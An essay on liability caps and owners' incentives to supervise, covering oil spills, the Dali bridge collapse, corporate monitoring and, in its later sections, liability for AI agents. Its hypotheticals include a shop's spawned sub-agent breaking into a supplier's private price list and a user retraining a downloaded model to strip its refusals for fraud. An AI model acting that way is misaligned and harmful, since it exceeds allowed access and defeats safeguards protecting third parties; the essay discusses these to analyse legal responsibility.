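In April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed for 87 days. BP had leased the rig from its owner, Transocean, which asked a court to limit its liability to just under $27 million, according to Claims Journal (2010). After the Justice Department objected, Transocean accepted that the limit did not cover the government's claims under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

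In 2014 the trial judge refused to let Transocean limit its liability. Its crew could have sent the escaping gas overboard but did not, and the company knew that its crews lacked the training to do so. It had also neglected maintenance of the blowout preventer, the set of valves meant to seal the well. The judge treated these as the company's failures, not just the crew's. By then Transocean had agreed to pay $1 billion in civil penalties and $400 million in criminal penalties, as JURIST's *Transocean agrees to $1.4 billion settlement over Gulf oil spill* (2013) reported. It later settled with businesses and individuals for $211 million, almost eight times the limit it had asked for, according to the Associated Press' *$211 Million Settlement Reached With Transocean in 2010 Deepwater Oil Spill* (2015).

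The Oil Pollution Act had its own cap, which the law firm Anderson Kill put at about $75 million in 2010. BP waived it. The cap would in any case have disappeared if a breach of federal safety rules had caused the spill, even a breach by an employee or contractor. Under that rule, an owner can't keep the cap by staying ignorant of what its contractors do, so it has more reason to check their work.

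The judge found the conduct of BP's employees reckless enough to justify punitive damages. But under precedent in that part of the country, an employer owed them only if the misconduct came from company policy, or if a policy-making official had taken part in it or approved it. The judge doubted that it should matter whether an executive or a supervisor on the rig had misread a pressure test, but he had to follow the precedent. Under such a rule, a company can reduce its exposure to punitive damages by leaving dangerous decisions to people of lower rank.

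### The Dali

On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed and killed six road workers. The ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its operator, Synergy Marine, asked to limit their liability to about $43.7 million, the estimated value of the damaged ship. *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, estimates the cost of a new bridge at $4.3–5.2 billion. The cap would have been about 1% of the cost of the new bridge alone. In the courier example, the company stopped supervising once its liability fell below a third of the harm.

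The investigators traced the first blackout to a loose signal wire, which an inspection with a thermal camera might have found. A second blackout followed because the crew was using a flushing pump to supply fuel to two generators. The pump was designed to clean the pipes and did not restart by itself. The NTSB called Synergy's oversight inadequate because the company had not stopped this use of the pump on the Dali and at least one other ship.

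The company's knowledge then became the subject of a criminal case. The Justice Department's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted* announced charges in May 2026 against two Synergy companies and the superintendent responsible for the ship. Prosecutors allege, among other things, that he falsely told investigators he did not know how the crew used the pump. In its *Statement in Response to DOJ Indictment Relating to MV DALI* (2026), Synergy calls the allegations baseless and the pump irrelevant to the cause of the crash. No court has decided who is right. Baltimore's lawyers argued that a conviction would prove the companies could not use the cap. An operator under this rule therefore has a financial reason to deny knowledge as well as a reason to acquire it.

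The companies never had to prove their ignorance in the civil case. The federal government had already settled for about $102 million when Maryland settled for $2.25 billion in May 2026, and the families of the dead settled for undisclosed sums. On 1 June, the day the trial was due to start, the judge postponed it indefinitely, according to The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (2026).

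The two government settlements come to more than fifty times the claimed limit, but Maryland's still covers only about half the cost of the bridge. According to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026), the state reviewed the companies' resources and insurance limits and concluded that it could not get more from them. Insurance seems to have capped the payment more than the Act did. The Act may still have affected the bargaining. The Daily Record (2024) quotes a victims' lawyer who thought it impossible to negotiate "with the hammer of limitation of liability over our heads".

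A 1927 Supreme Court decision also bars claims for purely economic loss unless the accident damaged property in which the claimant had an interest. On 25 August 2026 the judge applied that rule and dismissed most of these claims (Simpson, 2026, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*). Dockworkers who lost work while wreckage blocked the harbour therefore got nothing. The city could still sue over a damaged water main, and four cargo claims survived. Under this rule, a shipowner would not be liable for the dockworkers' lost wages even if Congress repealed the 1851 Act.

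In July 2026 the House of Representatives voted to cap foreign shipowners' liability at five times the value of the ship and its freight, according to K&L Gates' *House Passes Historic NDAA Maritime Amendments* (2026). American owners would keep the existing limit. An earlier bill would have set the cap at ten times the value, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Bill Would Make Shipowner Pay More for Destruction of Key Bridge*. Ignoring freight, the cap for the Dali would be about $220 million under the House measure and $440 million under the earlier bill, or roughly 5% and 10% of the lower estimate for the bridge. Both amounts are too low to make an owner take the full loss into account.

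Neither disaster shows how much safer ships would be without the Act. Owners also risk losing the ship, its income and their insurance, and those losses do not depend on the cap.

### Small firms and subsidiaries

Companies offer better evidence because there are thousands of them and the law has changed at known times. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins examined whether businesses had moved dangerous work into small firms to escape claims. They studied illnesses, such as cancer from industrial chemicals, that appear years after exposure, by which time a small firm may have closed.

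Ringleb and Wiggins compared industries in 1967, before lawsuits over illnesses from workplace exposure became common, with the same industries in 1980. They found that the number of small firms had grown more in industries where workers were more exposed to carcinogens. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by roughly 20%.

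The study counted firms and did not measure accidents or illnesses. It also had no data on why each firm had formed. Hazardous industries may have split into smaller firms for other reasons, such as the lighter regulation small employers faced in those years. The study is reasonable evidence that liability affects how businesses organise themselves, but it does not show how much less careful the small firms were.

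In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel measured something closer to care. They used the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), on a parent company's liability for cleaning up pollution at its subsidiary's chemical plant in Michigan. Before the ruling, federal courts in some regions held parents liable if they controlled a subsidiary, while courts in others protected them unless they had abused the corporate form. The Supreme Court adopted a single, more protective rule, under which a parent is liable on its own account only if it managed or directed operations specifically related to pollution, such as waste disposal.

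The ruling thus gave parent companies more protection in the first group of regions and changed little in the second. Akey and Appel compared the toxic emissions that plants in the two groups reported to the Environmental Protection Agency before and after 1998. Emissions from subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection rose by 5–9% relative to the others. These plants had invested less in equipment and processes that reduce pollution, and production did not explain the increase in emissions.

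The estimate relies on emissions that plants report themselves, and the pounds of chemicals released are an imperfect guide to the harm. It also assumes that emissions in the two groups of regions would otherwise have moved together. The change in the law was modest, since parents in every region had some protection before 1998, so the result does not show what would happen if limited liability disappeared altogether.

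The *Bestfoods* rule may also have changed who did the supervising. A parent that sends its own engineers to manage a subsidiary's waste risks becoming liable for it, so leaving the waste to local managers is safer. Akey and Appel's figures can't separate this effect from that of the parent's smaller financial stake, but both would lead to less spending on pollution control.

### Bonds for Texas oil and gas wells

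If the problem is that small firms can't pay for the harm they cause, the state can require them to find someone who will. Operators must plug an oil or gas well with cement once it stops producing, or brine and oil may leak into groundwater. Plugging earns the operator nothing, and if an operator goes bankrupt before plugging a well, the state is left with the "orphaned" well and has to pay to plug it.

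In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring almost all oil and gas operators to post a *surety bond* or equivalent security. In a surety bond, a financial company promises to pay the state if the operator fails to clean up, and can then claim the money back from the operator. Many operators could previously pay a small annual fee instead. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studies the change using about twenty years of data on individual firms. Operators had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, so the rule reached different firms in different months.

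About 5% of producers left the market almost immediately. They were mostly small and had worse environmental records than the firms that stayed. Among the remaining firms, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 5% on average. The largest 20%, which produced most of the oil, did not change their output. Firms orphaned fewer wells and broke fewer rules protecting groundwater.

These are large effects for small bonds. An operator needed a bond of $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more. At 99 wells the bond covered only about $505 per well, far less than it usually costs to plug one. The surety's decision whether to issue a bond probably mattered more than the amount. A surety charges a sound operator a small percentage of the bond each year, but may demand collateral from a weak one or refuse to cover it. The state had thus given a private company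 a reason to examine each operator before it drilled.

The results do not show that every exit was desirable. Some careful firms may have left because they lacked cash, as Shavell's warning about minimum assets suggests. The rule also covered the whole state, so some comparisons are between years when oil prices and drilling methods were changing too. Still, the judgment-proof model predicts both the environmental improvement and the departure of firms with bad records.

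### Nuclear power plants

American nuclear operators have a much larger fund. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for a reactor, and companies were unwilling to build plants that could ruin them. The Act capped liability for an accident, and the government promised up to $500 million on top of the private insurance. Congress later made the industry provide this additional cover, and in 2024 extended the scheme to 2065.

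Each large reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must pay up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a 5% surcharge if claims and legal costs exceed the fund. No operator pays more than about $24.7 million per reactor in a year. With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16.3 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has committed to consider how to compensate the remaining victims. In a serious accident, operators give up the defence that they were not at fault.

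Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of harm to the public. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and reactor operators pay the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million for each of 95 reactors. The fund compensates the victims in full, but the operator that caused the accident pays the same amount per reactor as every other operator. An operator with a single reactor would pay only 1% of the harm it caused, so the threat of damages gives it little reason to spend more on safety.

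The arrangement does give nuclear operators a strong reason to watch one another, since they share most of the bill for another operator's accident. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades its members' plants. The industry's property insurer uses the grades in setting premiums. The operators also feared tighter regulation and the loss of public support, so shared liability was not their only motive.

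Operators also have much to lose on their own site. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, while cleaning up the wrecked reactor cost about $1 billion. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the cap partly because it reasoned that the utility itself would probably suffer the largest loss in an accident. The utility did at Three Mile Island, where little radiation escaped. But after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, the estimated cost of compensation and decontamination outside the plant was well over $100 billion, more than six times the American fund.

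Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not have to insure the worst accidents. Economists have tried to value it by multiplying the losses above the cap by their probability. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the version of the Act then in force was worth about $22 million per reactor a year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of nuclear electricity. The estimates differ so much because there have been too few very large accidents to know how likely they are. The estimates measure money that the public gives up, so a low figure does not prove that the cap has little effect on safety.

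### What the caps buy

Defenders of a cap usually argue that useful investment would not happen without it. An investor who might lose everything through a captain's mistake may refuse to buy a share in a ship, and an insurer may not quote a price for a loss with no upper limit. The argument was strong for nuclear power in 1957. It is weaker for shipping today, because insurers cover losses many times a ship's value and, as The Maritime Executive notes, foreign shipowners and their insurers are among the main beneficiaries of an Act meant to build up an American fleet.

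An activity that can go ahead only if victims bear part of the loss may not be worth having, as the courier's rounds showed. But that depends on what would replace it. Coal plants do not pay for most of the harm their smoke does, so making nuclear operators alone bear their full risk could shift electricity production to a more dangerous source.

Defenders of capped liability also point out that people other than the owner can supervise. Federal inspectors work permanently at nuclear plants and can shut one down before anyone is hurt. Shipping has classification societies, private bodies that set technical standards and inspect ships against them. But an inspector who checks a ship against a standard can miss a danger that the standard permits. The Dali's main engine, for example, shut down automatically when its cooling pump lost power, and this design met the classification standard in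 force when the ship was built.

Lenders have their own money at risk, but they care about accidents mainly when one might stop the borrower from repaying. Rohan Pitchford showed in a 1995 model that making lenders fully liable to victims can make accidents more frequent. The lender charges more when no accident happens, so the borrower has less to lose from an accident.

### The design of the fund

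| Arrangement | Fund and who sets it | Who else has reason to watch | What removes the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shipowner | Ship's value after the accident, plus freight, under a formula set by Congress | Insurers, classification societies | Managers knew or should have known of the fault |
| Subsidiary | Whatever its parent leaves in it | Lenders | Parent ran the polluting operations or abused the corporate form |
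| Texas well operator | Bond of $25,000–250,000, set by the state | Surety | No cap by law, but bankruptcy limits payment |
| Nuclear operator | About $16.3 billion, under a formula set by Congress | Insurers, other operators, federal inspectors | Nothing the operator does |

The Texas bonds were tiny compared with the nuclear fund, yet the best evidence of improved safety comes from them. A fund's size determines how much it can pay victims, but its effect on oversight depends on how much owners lose from their own accidents and whether anyone else can refuse to let careless owners operate. The Texas bonds worked well as a way to refuse careless owners. The nuclear scheme also relies on such refusals, because it spreads payments across the industry, which removes most of an owner's loss from its own accidents.

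Where no outsider has that power, the size of the fund and who sets it matter much more. A parent company can choose to leave few assets in a subsidiary. A shipowner's fund shrinks as the damage to the ship grows, even though the harm to others may be growing too. A legislature could avoid both problems by basing the fund on the harm the activity might cause, for example by setting a bond at the real cost of plugging each well.

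The exception for knowledge can strengthen or weaken the owner's incentive to supervise. If ignorance protects the owner, or if taking part in safety decisions makes it liable, the owner has a reason to stay uninvolved, as parent companies do under *Bestfoods*. The American shipping rule is better designed because the owner must prove that its managers neither knew nor should have known of the problem. The rule works best against lasting failures such as a lack of training, which leave traces in a company's records, and less well against a single mistake by a crew at sea.

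## When supervision creates evidence against the supervisor

Much of the evidence a victim's lawyer wants exists only because a company was checking on its own staff. A report that warns of a van's worn brakes may prevent a crash, but if the van crashes anyway, the report may increase the damages the company pays, either by proving that it knew of the danger or by revealing that its van was involved. An owner who foresees this has a reason to check less.

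### Paying more for having known

Suppose the courier company's liability is capped at 500, but the company loses the cap if its records show that it knew of the danger. The harm is again 1,000, and each level of oversight has the same cost and risk as before. A company that does not supervise has no such records, so it keeps the cap and expects to pay 50 per round. A company that supervises has fewer accidents, but suppose its records prove knowledge in 60% of those that still happen. Each accident then costs it 800 on average. Oversight and expected liability together cost 20 + 32 = 52 with basic oversight and 45 + 8 = 53 with full oversight, so the company does best not to supervise.

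Under the same cap but without the knowledge rule, the company chose basic oversight. The rule, which was meant to punish owners who tolerate known dangers, therefore raised the risk of an accident from 4% to 10%. Basic oversight would still be cheaper than none if the records incriminated the company in fewer than half of the remaining accidents. Roman masters, dog owners and shipowners all faced a similar incentive.

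Courts can deal with the most obvious evasions. Under the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, someone who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. The doctrine can apply to a manager who leaves a report unopened because she fears what is in it. It is much less useful against a company that never commissioned the report and so had no particular suspicion.

An "ought to have known" standard covers that company too, because it removes the liability cap whenever reasonable supervision would have uncovered the danger. Suppose courts find that it would have done so in 60% of accidents, whether or not the company supervised. The company then saves nothing by staying ignorant, so it returns to basic oversight.

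| Rule | No oversight | Basic | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 500 in every case | 50 | **40** | 50 |
| Company loses the cap if records show it knew | **50** | 52 | 53 |
| Company loses the cap if it knew or ought to have known | 80 | **52** | 53 |
| Company loses the cap unless it supervised fully | 100 | 60 | **50** |

Under the "ought to have known" standard, the company still stops at basic oversight, because it would lose the cap just as often if it supervised more thoroughly. The rule in the last row leads it to supervise fully, because it then keeps the cap whatever its records contain.

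In this example, courts could make many mistakes and still remove the advantage of ignorance. Basic oversight becomes cheaper than none once a company without oversight loses the cap in slightly more than 4% of accidents. Getting companies to supervise by the right amount is harder. A court has to decide what checks a reasonable company would have made, what those checks would have found and whether anyone could have acted in time, even though the company may never have made them. American shipping law puts part of this burden on owners by making them prove their ignorance.

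### Monitoring that identifies the owner

Strict liability without a cap makes the owner's knowledge irrelevant, but it can still penalise supervision. Suppose the courier's drivers sometimes hit cyclists and drive on. Without oversight, victims can trace only 30% of these accidents to the company. Delivery records from basic oversight raise this to 80%, and cameras under full oversight raise it to 100%. The company's combined cost of oversight and expected damages is 30 with no oversight, 52 with basic and 55 with full. It therefore chooses no oversight, although an unsupervised round costs the company and the cyclists 100 together.

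*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) gave this problem its name, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) built a general analysis of corporate liability around it. Arlen and Kraakman concentrate on deliberate wrongs that employees try to hide, such as fraud or illegal dumping. Monitoring lowers the firm's expected payments by deterring some employees, which they call the *deterrent effect*, but raises them by exposing more of the wrongs that still happen, which they call the *liability enhancement effect*.

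In their example, five employees commit a wrong if the firm does not monitor, and the authorities detect one wrong in five. If the firm monitors, only three employees commit a wrong, but the authorities detect half of the wrongs. With a fine of 100 per detected wrong, the firm expects to pay 100 in fines without monitoring and 150 with it, plus the cost of monitoring. Doubling the fine widens the gap in expected fines from 50 to 100.

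Firms have good reason to expect investigators to obtain their records. Arlen and Kraakman mention the trading firm Princeton Newport, whose trading records led the government to suspect an employee. The government later found evidence against the firm itself in the firm's documents and taped phone calls.

Higher damages could make full oversight worthwhile for the company in the courier example, because oversight reduces its expected payment from 30 to 10, but they would have to exceed 2,250. At that level, a fully supervised round would cost the company 67.5 instead of 55, and the company would cancel some rounds that were worth running. Arlen and Kraakman find the same conflict in general, because a fixed penalty high enough to make firms monitor properly is too high for their other decisions, such as how much to produce.

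Not all supervision has this drawback. A pharmacy that locks its drug cabinet makes theft harder without making the remaining thefts easier to prosecute. Arlen and Kraakman think strict liability usually works best for preventive measures like this, because the firm knows more than a court about which ones are worth their cost. Their objection to strict liability concerns monitoring, investigating and reporting.

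Strict liability also makes it hard for a firm to convince its employees that it is watching. Suppose the firm in the example announces that it will monitor, and its employees believe it. Only three of them then commit the wrong, and the firm expects to pay 60 if it secretly doesn't monitor but 150 if it does. Employees who understand this may ignore the announcement. A rule that rewards monitoring makes the announcement more believable, provided that a court can later check whether the firm monitored.

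### Lower penalties for owners who monitor and report

Arlen and Kraakman would keep every firm strictly liable but set two levels of penalty. A firm that monitored properly, investigated and reported what it found would pay a penalty equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection under good monitoring. Any other firm would pay the harm divided by the much lower chance of detection without monitoring.

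For the courier company, the lower penalty is 1,000, because full oversight reveals every accident. The higher penalty is 1,000 ÷ 0.3, or about 3,333. The company's totals are now 100 with no oversight, about 127 with basic oversight and 55 with full oversight, so it supervises fully. It still pays 1,000 for each accident, so it also has a reason to hire careful drivers and cancel rounds that aren't worth their full cost. A pure duty to monitor would not give it that reason.

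The higher penalty is also needed to make reporting worthwhile. Suppose a camera records an accident that the cyclist has a 30% chance of tracing to the company. If the company would pay 1,000 whether it reports the accident or is traced, staying silent costs it 300 on average. If it would pay 3,333 when traced after staying silent, silence costs it 1,000 on average, the same as reporting, and more if an employee might reveal the recording.

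Under this solution, courts must identify good monitoring and estimate the chances of detection. It is also hard to fit into an ordinary lawsuit, where damages normally only compensate for the loss, so the higher penalty might have to include a public fine or punitive damages. A small courier may also be unable to pay 3,333. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that, for such firms, the state could inspect monitoring programmes and punish shortcomings before anyone commits a wrong.

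The federal guidelines for sentencing companies, in force since 1991, follow a similar plan. Arlen and Kraakman wrote in 1997 that a large firm might reduce its maximum fine from four times the base amount to twice that amount by reporting a crime, cooperating and accepting responsibility. If this halves the fine, reporting pays only if the authorities would otherwise have at least a 50% chance of discovering the crime. The same credit could cut a smaller firm's multiple from 2.4 to 0.4. They object that the reduction depends on matters such as firm size, when it should depend on how much monitoring increases the chance of detection.

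Their model also assumes that firms care only about profit. In *Battle for our Souls*, Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) revise the theory using psychological evidence that people care about others and respond to social condemnation as well as penalties. Some managers will therefore investigate a danger even when not knowing about it would save the firm money.

### Evidence from environmental self-reporting

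Environmental regulators have tried giving such credit, with mixed results. Companies clearly need to check themselves. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) reports that Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks at four Texas facilities, which produced at least four million pieces of data. It also describes how the brewer Coors investigated its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors told the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines for a problem the state would not have found by itself.

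In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted its Audit Policy. A company could avoid the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation if it found the problem through a systematic audit, disclosed it within 21 days and corrected it within 60. The company might still have to give up any money it had saved by breaking the rules. The policy excluded repeated violations and those that caused or might cause serious harm.

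By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and colleagues found most of the disclosed violations were minor. Failures to file reports or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations companies disclosed, but 17% of those in the EPA's ordinary cases. The telephone company GTE alone reported 511 failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The fines before any reduction also suggested the disclosed violations were less serious.

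The exclusion for serious harm may explain part of this difference, but the cost of correcting a violation may explain more. In the model used in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford 2005), a company discloses a violation only if the reduced fine plus the cost of correction is less than it can expect to pay by staying silent. Suppose correction costs 500, the full fine is 1,000 and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding the violation. Staying silent then costs 300 on average, which is 20% of the combined 1,500, so the company won't disclose even if doing so cancels the whole fine. A missing form costs almost nothing to correct, so it is much more likely to be worth reporting.

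Studies of companies' later behaviour are more encouraging but disagree about legal protection for audits. Stafford estimated that a typical hazardous-waste facility had a 21% chance of a violation without any audit policy. The federal policy had little clear effect. State laws that made audit documents *privileged*, so opponents could not obtain them or use them in court, were associated with a fall of about three percentage points in that chance. State self-policing policies were associated with a fall of four points, although inspections were also less frequent in those states.

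Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, studied air pollution by large companies and found that privilege went with worse compliance, the opposite of Stafford's finding. Facilities that audited themselves complied more often, but neither privilege nor immunity from penalties had a significant effect on whether companies conducted audits. The two studies cover different laws and companies, so they don't directly contradict each other. But Stafford did not measure how many facilities conducted audits, so Khanna and Widyawati's result is more direct evidence that privilege fails to encourage audits.

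*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted their attention away from these firms. An earlier version of the study (Toffel and Short, 2008) found both effects only at facilities with good past records. Credit for disclosure may therefore do more to identify careful owners than to improve careless ones. Firms also chose whether to disclose, and those already planning to improve may have been more willing.

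### Activity logs, incident reports and tests of AI agents

The same problem arises with AI agents, because the records a deployer needs for supervision are also useful to people who sue it. Suppose a shop's AI agent wrongly cancels a customer's order in March, and its activity log records the reason. An engineer can use the log to correct the agent. If nobody does, and the agent repeats the mistake in June and causes a much larger loss, the log proves that the shop had the information it needed to correct the agent. An incident report is stronger evidence of knowledge, because whoever wrote it knew about the mistake. A developer's test results can prove that the developer knew of a dangerous behaviour before releasing the model.

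Some legal rules already favour deployers who know little about their agents and have little control over them. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. In American copyright law, contributory liability requires specific knowledge or wilful blindness, and vicarious liability requires the right and ability to supervise. A user who gave a general instruction and could not follow what the agents did may escape both kinds of liability.

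Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat a system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care its developers and deployers took. Careful ones would then have a reason to document their controls, because the records could help them in court. But a company could install impressive controls and ignore their warnings, so a court would have to examine how staff used the controls.

The deterrent effect that Arlen and Kraakman describe depends on employees fearing punishment. Nobody can fine or imprison an AI agent, so monitoring one reduces harm mainly by letting someone stop or correct it. Strict liability gives a deployer a good reason to use a monitor that blocks a wrongful payment before it leaves the account. It gives a weaker reason to keep detailed records of completed payments, especially if victims could not trace those payments without the records.

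**Logging duties.** A law can require every deployer to keep activity logs, so that a company can no longer avoid being traced by not supervising. If the logs let victims trace every accident in the courier example, the company again bears the whole loss and chooses full oversight. Courts can also check compliance fairly easily, since a missing month of logs is easier to notice than a careless reviewer. Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to assess recording equipment more reliably than human effort.

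However, a duty to keep logs does not require anyone to read them. If liability depends on actual knowledge, a deployer could avoid it by storing logs without reviewing them. Treating the deployer as knowing whatever its logs contain would remove this advantage, but a deployer with thousands of agents could not read every entry. It would need automated monitoring, and courts would have to decide which warnings a person should have seen. Otherwise the deployer could limit what it knows by setting its alarms to go off rarely. Logs may also contain customers' private messages and trade secrets, and storing them securely costs money.

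If an owner cannot produce adequate logs, a court could presume that its AI agent caused the harm or that the owner was careless. In the tracing example, an unsupervised company pays for only 30% of its accidents. If such a presumption raised that share above 52%, basic oversight would cost the company less than no oversight.

The presumption helps only a victim who knows whom to sue, and a person whose stolen data appears online may not know whose agent took it. The rule could also make a careful company pay for harm it did not cause if a server failure destroyed its logs. And the presumption must leave the owner owing at least as much as the worst log it replaces would have. Suppose missing records lead a court to presume only that the agent caused the harm, while the actual log would also prove the owner's knowledge and remove a 500 cap on liability. For harm of 1,000, the owner would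 save 500 by deleting the log. Roman law was more severe with a master who falsely denied having the slave, because he lost the right to surrender him.

A law could keep incident reports and test results out of court. According to FindLaw, American courts have rarely given companies' compliance audits this protection. The EPA opposed state laws that did, arguing that they "shield evidence of wrongdoing" and prevent states from investigating even the most serious violations (quoted in Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits*). For AI agents, the protected records might include the only explanation of why an agent acted as it did.

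Privilege may not make supervision worthwhile. If privilege keeps the chance of tracing the courier's accidents at 30% however closely the company supervises, the effect is the same as a cap of 300, and the company still chooses no oversight. Arlen and Kraakman object to audit privilege partly because small firms could not pay the much higher damages needed to correct this.

A narrower law could let regulators and other deployers see a report and bar victims from using it as evidence, while still allowing the underlying logs as evidence. This would spread warnings about a faulty model without hiding what happened. But the report could still lead investigators to the logs. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that firms would report serious wrongs merely because the authorities promised not to use the information against them. They prefer reducing the penalty, which doesn't require the authorities to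 ignore what they have learned.

The US government has so far put more emphasis on threats. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration's AI task force said in October 2026 companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and warned of unspecified consequences if they did not. The threat makes silence riskier, but a developer must also consider what disclosure will cost. That is hard to predict because, Eastland reports, courts have few precedents on how careful developers must be or whether developers or their users should pay.

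## Who answers for an AI agent: developer, deployer or user

A slave or a dog usually had one identifiable owner, but several parties have partial control over an AI agent. The developer trains the model, the deployer puts it into use, and the user gives it a particular task. A software firm may act as an intermediary, adding tools and standing instructions to a model it pays to access. These roles may all fall to one company or be divided among four companies in four countries.

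### What each party can control

| Means of preventing harm | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes what the model can do and what it refuses | Can sometimes retrain it for the job | Can retrain only a downloaded model |
| Testing | Tests the model before release | Tests the agent on its own tasks and systems | Can try a small task first |
| Permissions | Can restrict the tools it supplies | Decides which accounts, money and data the agent can reach | Can withhold access to personal accounts |
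| Instructions | Sets default rules | Sets the rules of the job | Sets the task |
| Monitoring | Can watch a model that runs on its own servers | Can watch what the agent does in its systems | Sees the results and sometimes the steps |
| Shutdown | Can cut off a hosted model, but not a downloaded one | Can revoke passwords and stop the agent | Can cancel the task |

A developer's precautions protect everyone who deals with the model, but the developer seldom knows what a particular agent is doing or how much money it can spend. The deployer knows both but usually cannot change the model. The deployer of a hosted model is therefore much like an employer who hires trained staff from an agency, except that the developer can monitor the model in use and withdraw it from all deployers at once.

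### Three agents and their owners

Suppose a shop's AI purchasing agent orders 5,000 lamps at 20 each instead of 50, making the bill 100,000 instead of 1,000. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. The shop will normally have to pay, unless the supplier knew or should have realised that the order was a mistake. This is close to the Roman rule for a shop manager's contracts, and the reason is the same, since the shop chose to let the agent buy things. The shop could also have stopped the order by limiting each payment to 2,000.

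The shop most naturally fills the owner's role here, but the developer may share the blame. If the same model misreads quantities for thousands of shops, one correction by the developer would prevent more errors than thousands of separate checks by the shops.

A consumer's shopping assistant is a harder case, because the consumer controls little beyond the request. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) discusses a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build personal agents that make purchases, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase that nobody wanted. The company that runs the assistant sets its spending rules and can test how it handles ambiguous requests. For most mistakes, that company looks more like the owner than the consumer does.

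Suppose the shop's agent starts five other agents to search for cheaper suppliers, and one of them breaks into a supplier's private price list. Nobody at the shop chose that agent or knew it existed. But if it uses the shop's account and passwords, the shop can limit how many agents its first agent may start and what they may do. Holding the shop liable for all of them gives it a reason to set those limits. Ulpian held a shipowner liable on similar grounds for a substitute his captain had appointed against orders.

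The answer changes if the shop's agent hands the search to an agent that another company runs. The shop cannot inspect or stop that agent, so the other company is more like an independent contractor and should be treated as its owner. Passwords and payment accounts may be better evidence of ownership than the chain of instructions, which can pass through several companies in a few seconds.

In the last case, a user downloads a model, retrains it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and uses it to defraud people. The developer cannot see this or switch the model off. The user controls everything that happens after the download and is clearly an owner, but may have no money to pay damages.

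The developer's share of liability depends on what it could have done before release, such as testing how easily users can remove the safeguards or leaving dangerous abilities out of the model. If the developer knew that a user could remove the safeguards in an afternoon, the modification was foreseeable and does not fully excuse the developer. The case against the developer is much weaker if the user taught the model to do something it could not do before.

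### The law in Europe and California

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The revised directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless. The victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

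A court can help the victim of an opaque system by ordering the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presuming a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causation where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that either is likely. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale while the product is still under its control, for example because it failed to supply a security update. A developer that hosts its model therefore has a continuing reason to fix defects in it.

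Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product, such as an AI model, outside the original manufacturer's control is treated as its manufacturer, but is not liable for defects in parts that the modification did not affect. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. This exempts a volunteer who publishes a model, but not a company that builds the same model into a product it sells.

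But the directive covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, though not for damage to property they use only for work. Businesses cannot claim, so neither the shop with 5,000 lamps nor the supplier whose price list the agent copied can recover anything under the directive. A deployer also does not usually count as a manufacturer, unless it substantially modifies the product or sells it under its own name.

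The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped victims prove carelessness by those responsible for AI systems, including deployers. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a careless act had caused what the AI did. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A victim of a careless deployer must therefore rely on the ordinary negligence law of the relevant member state.

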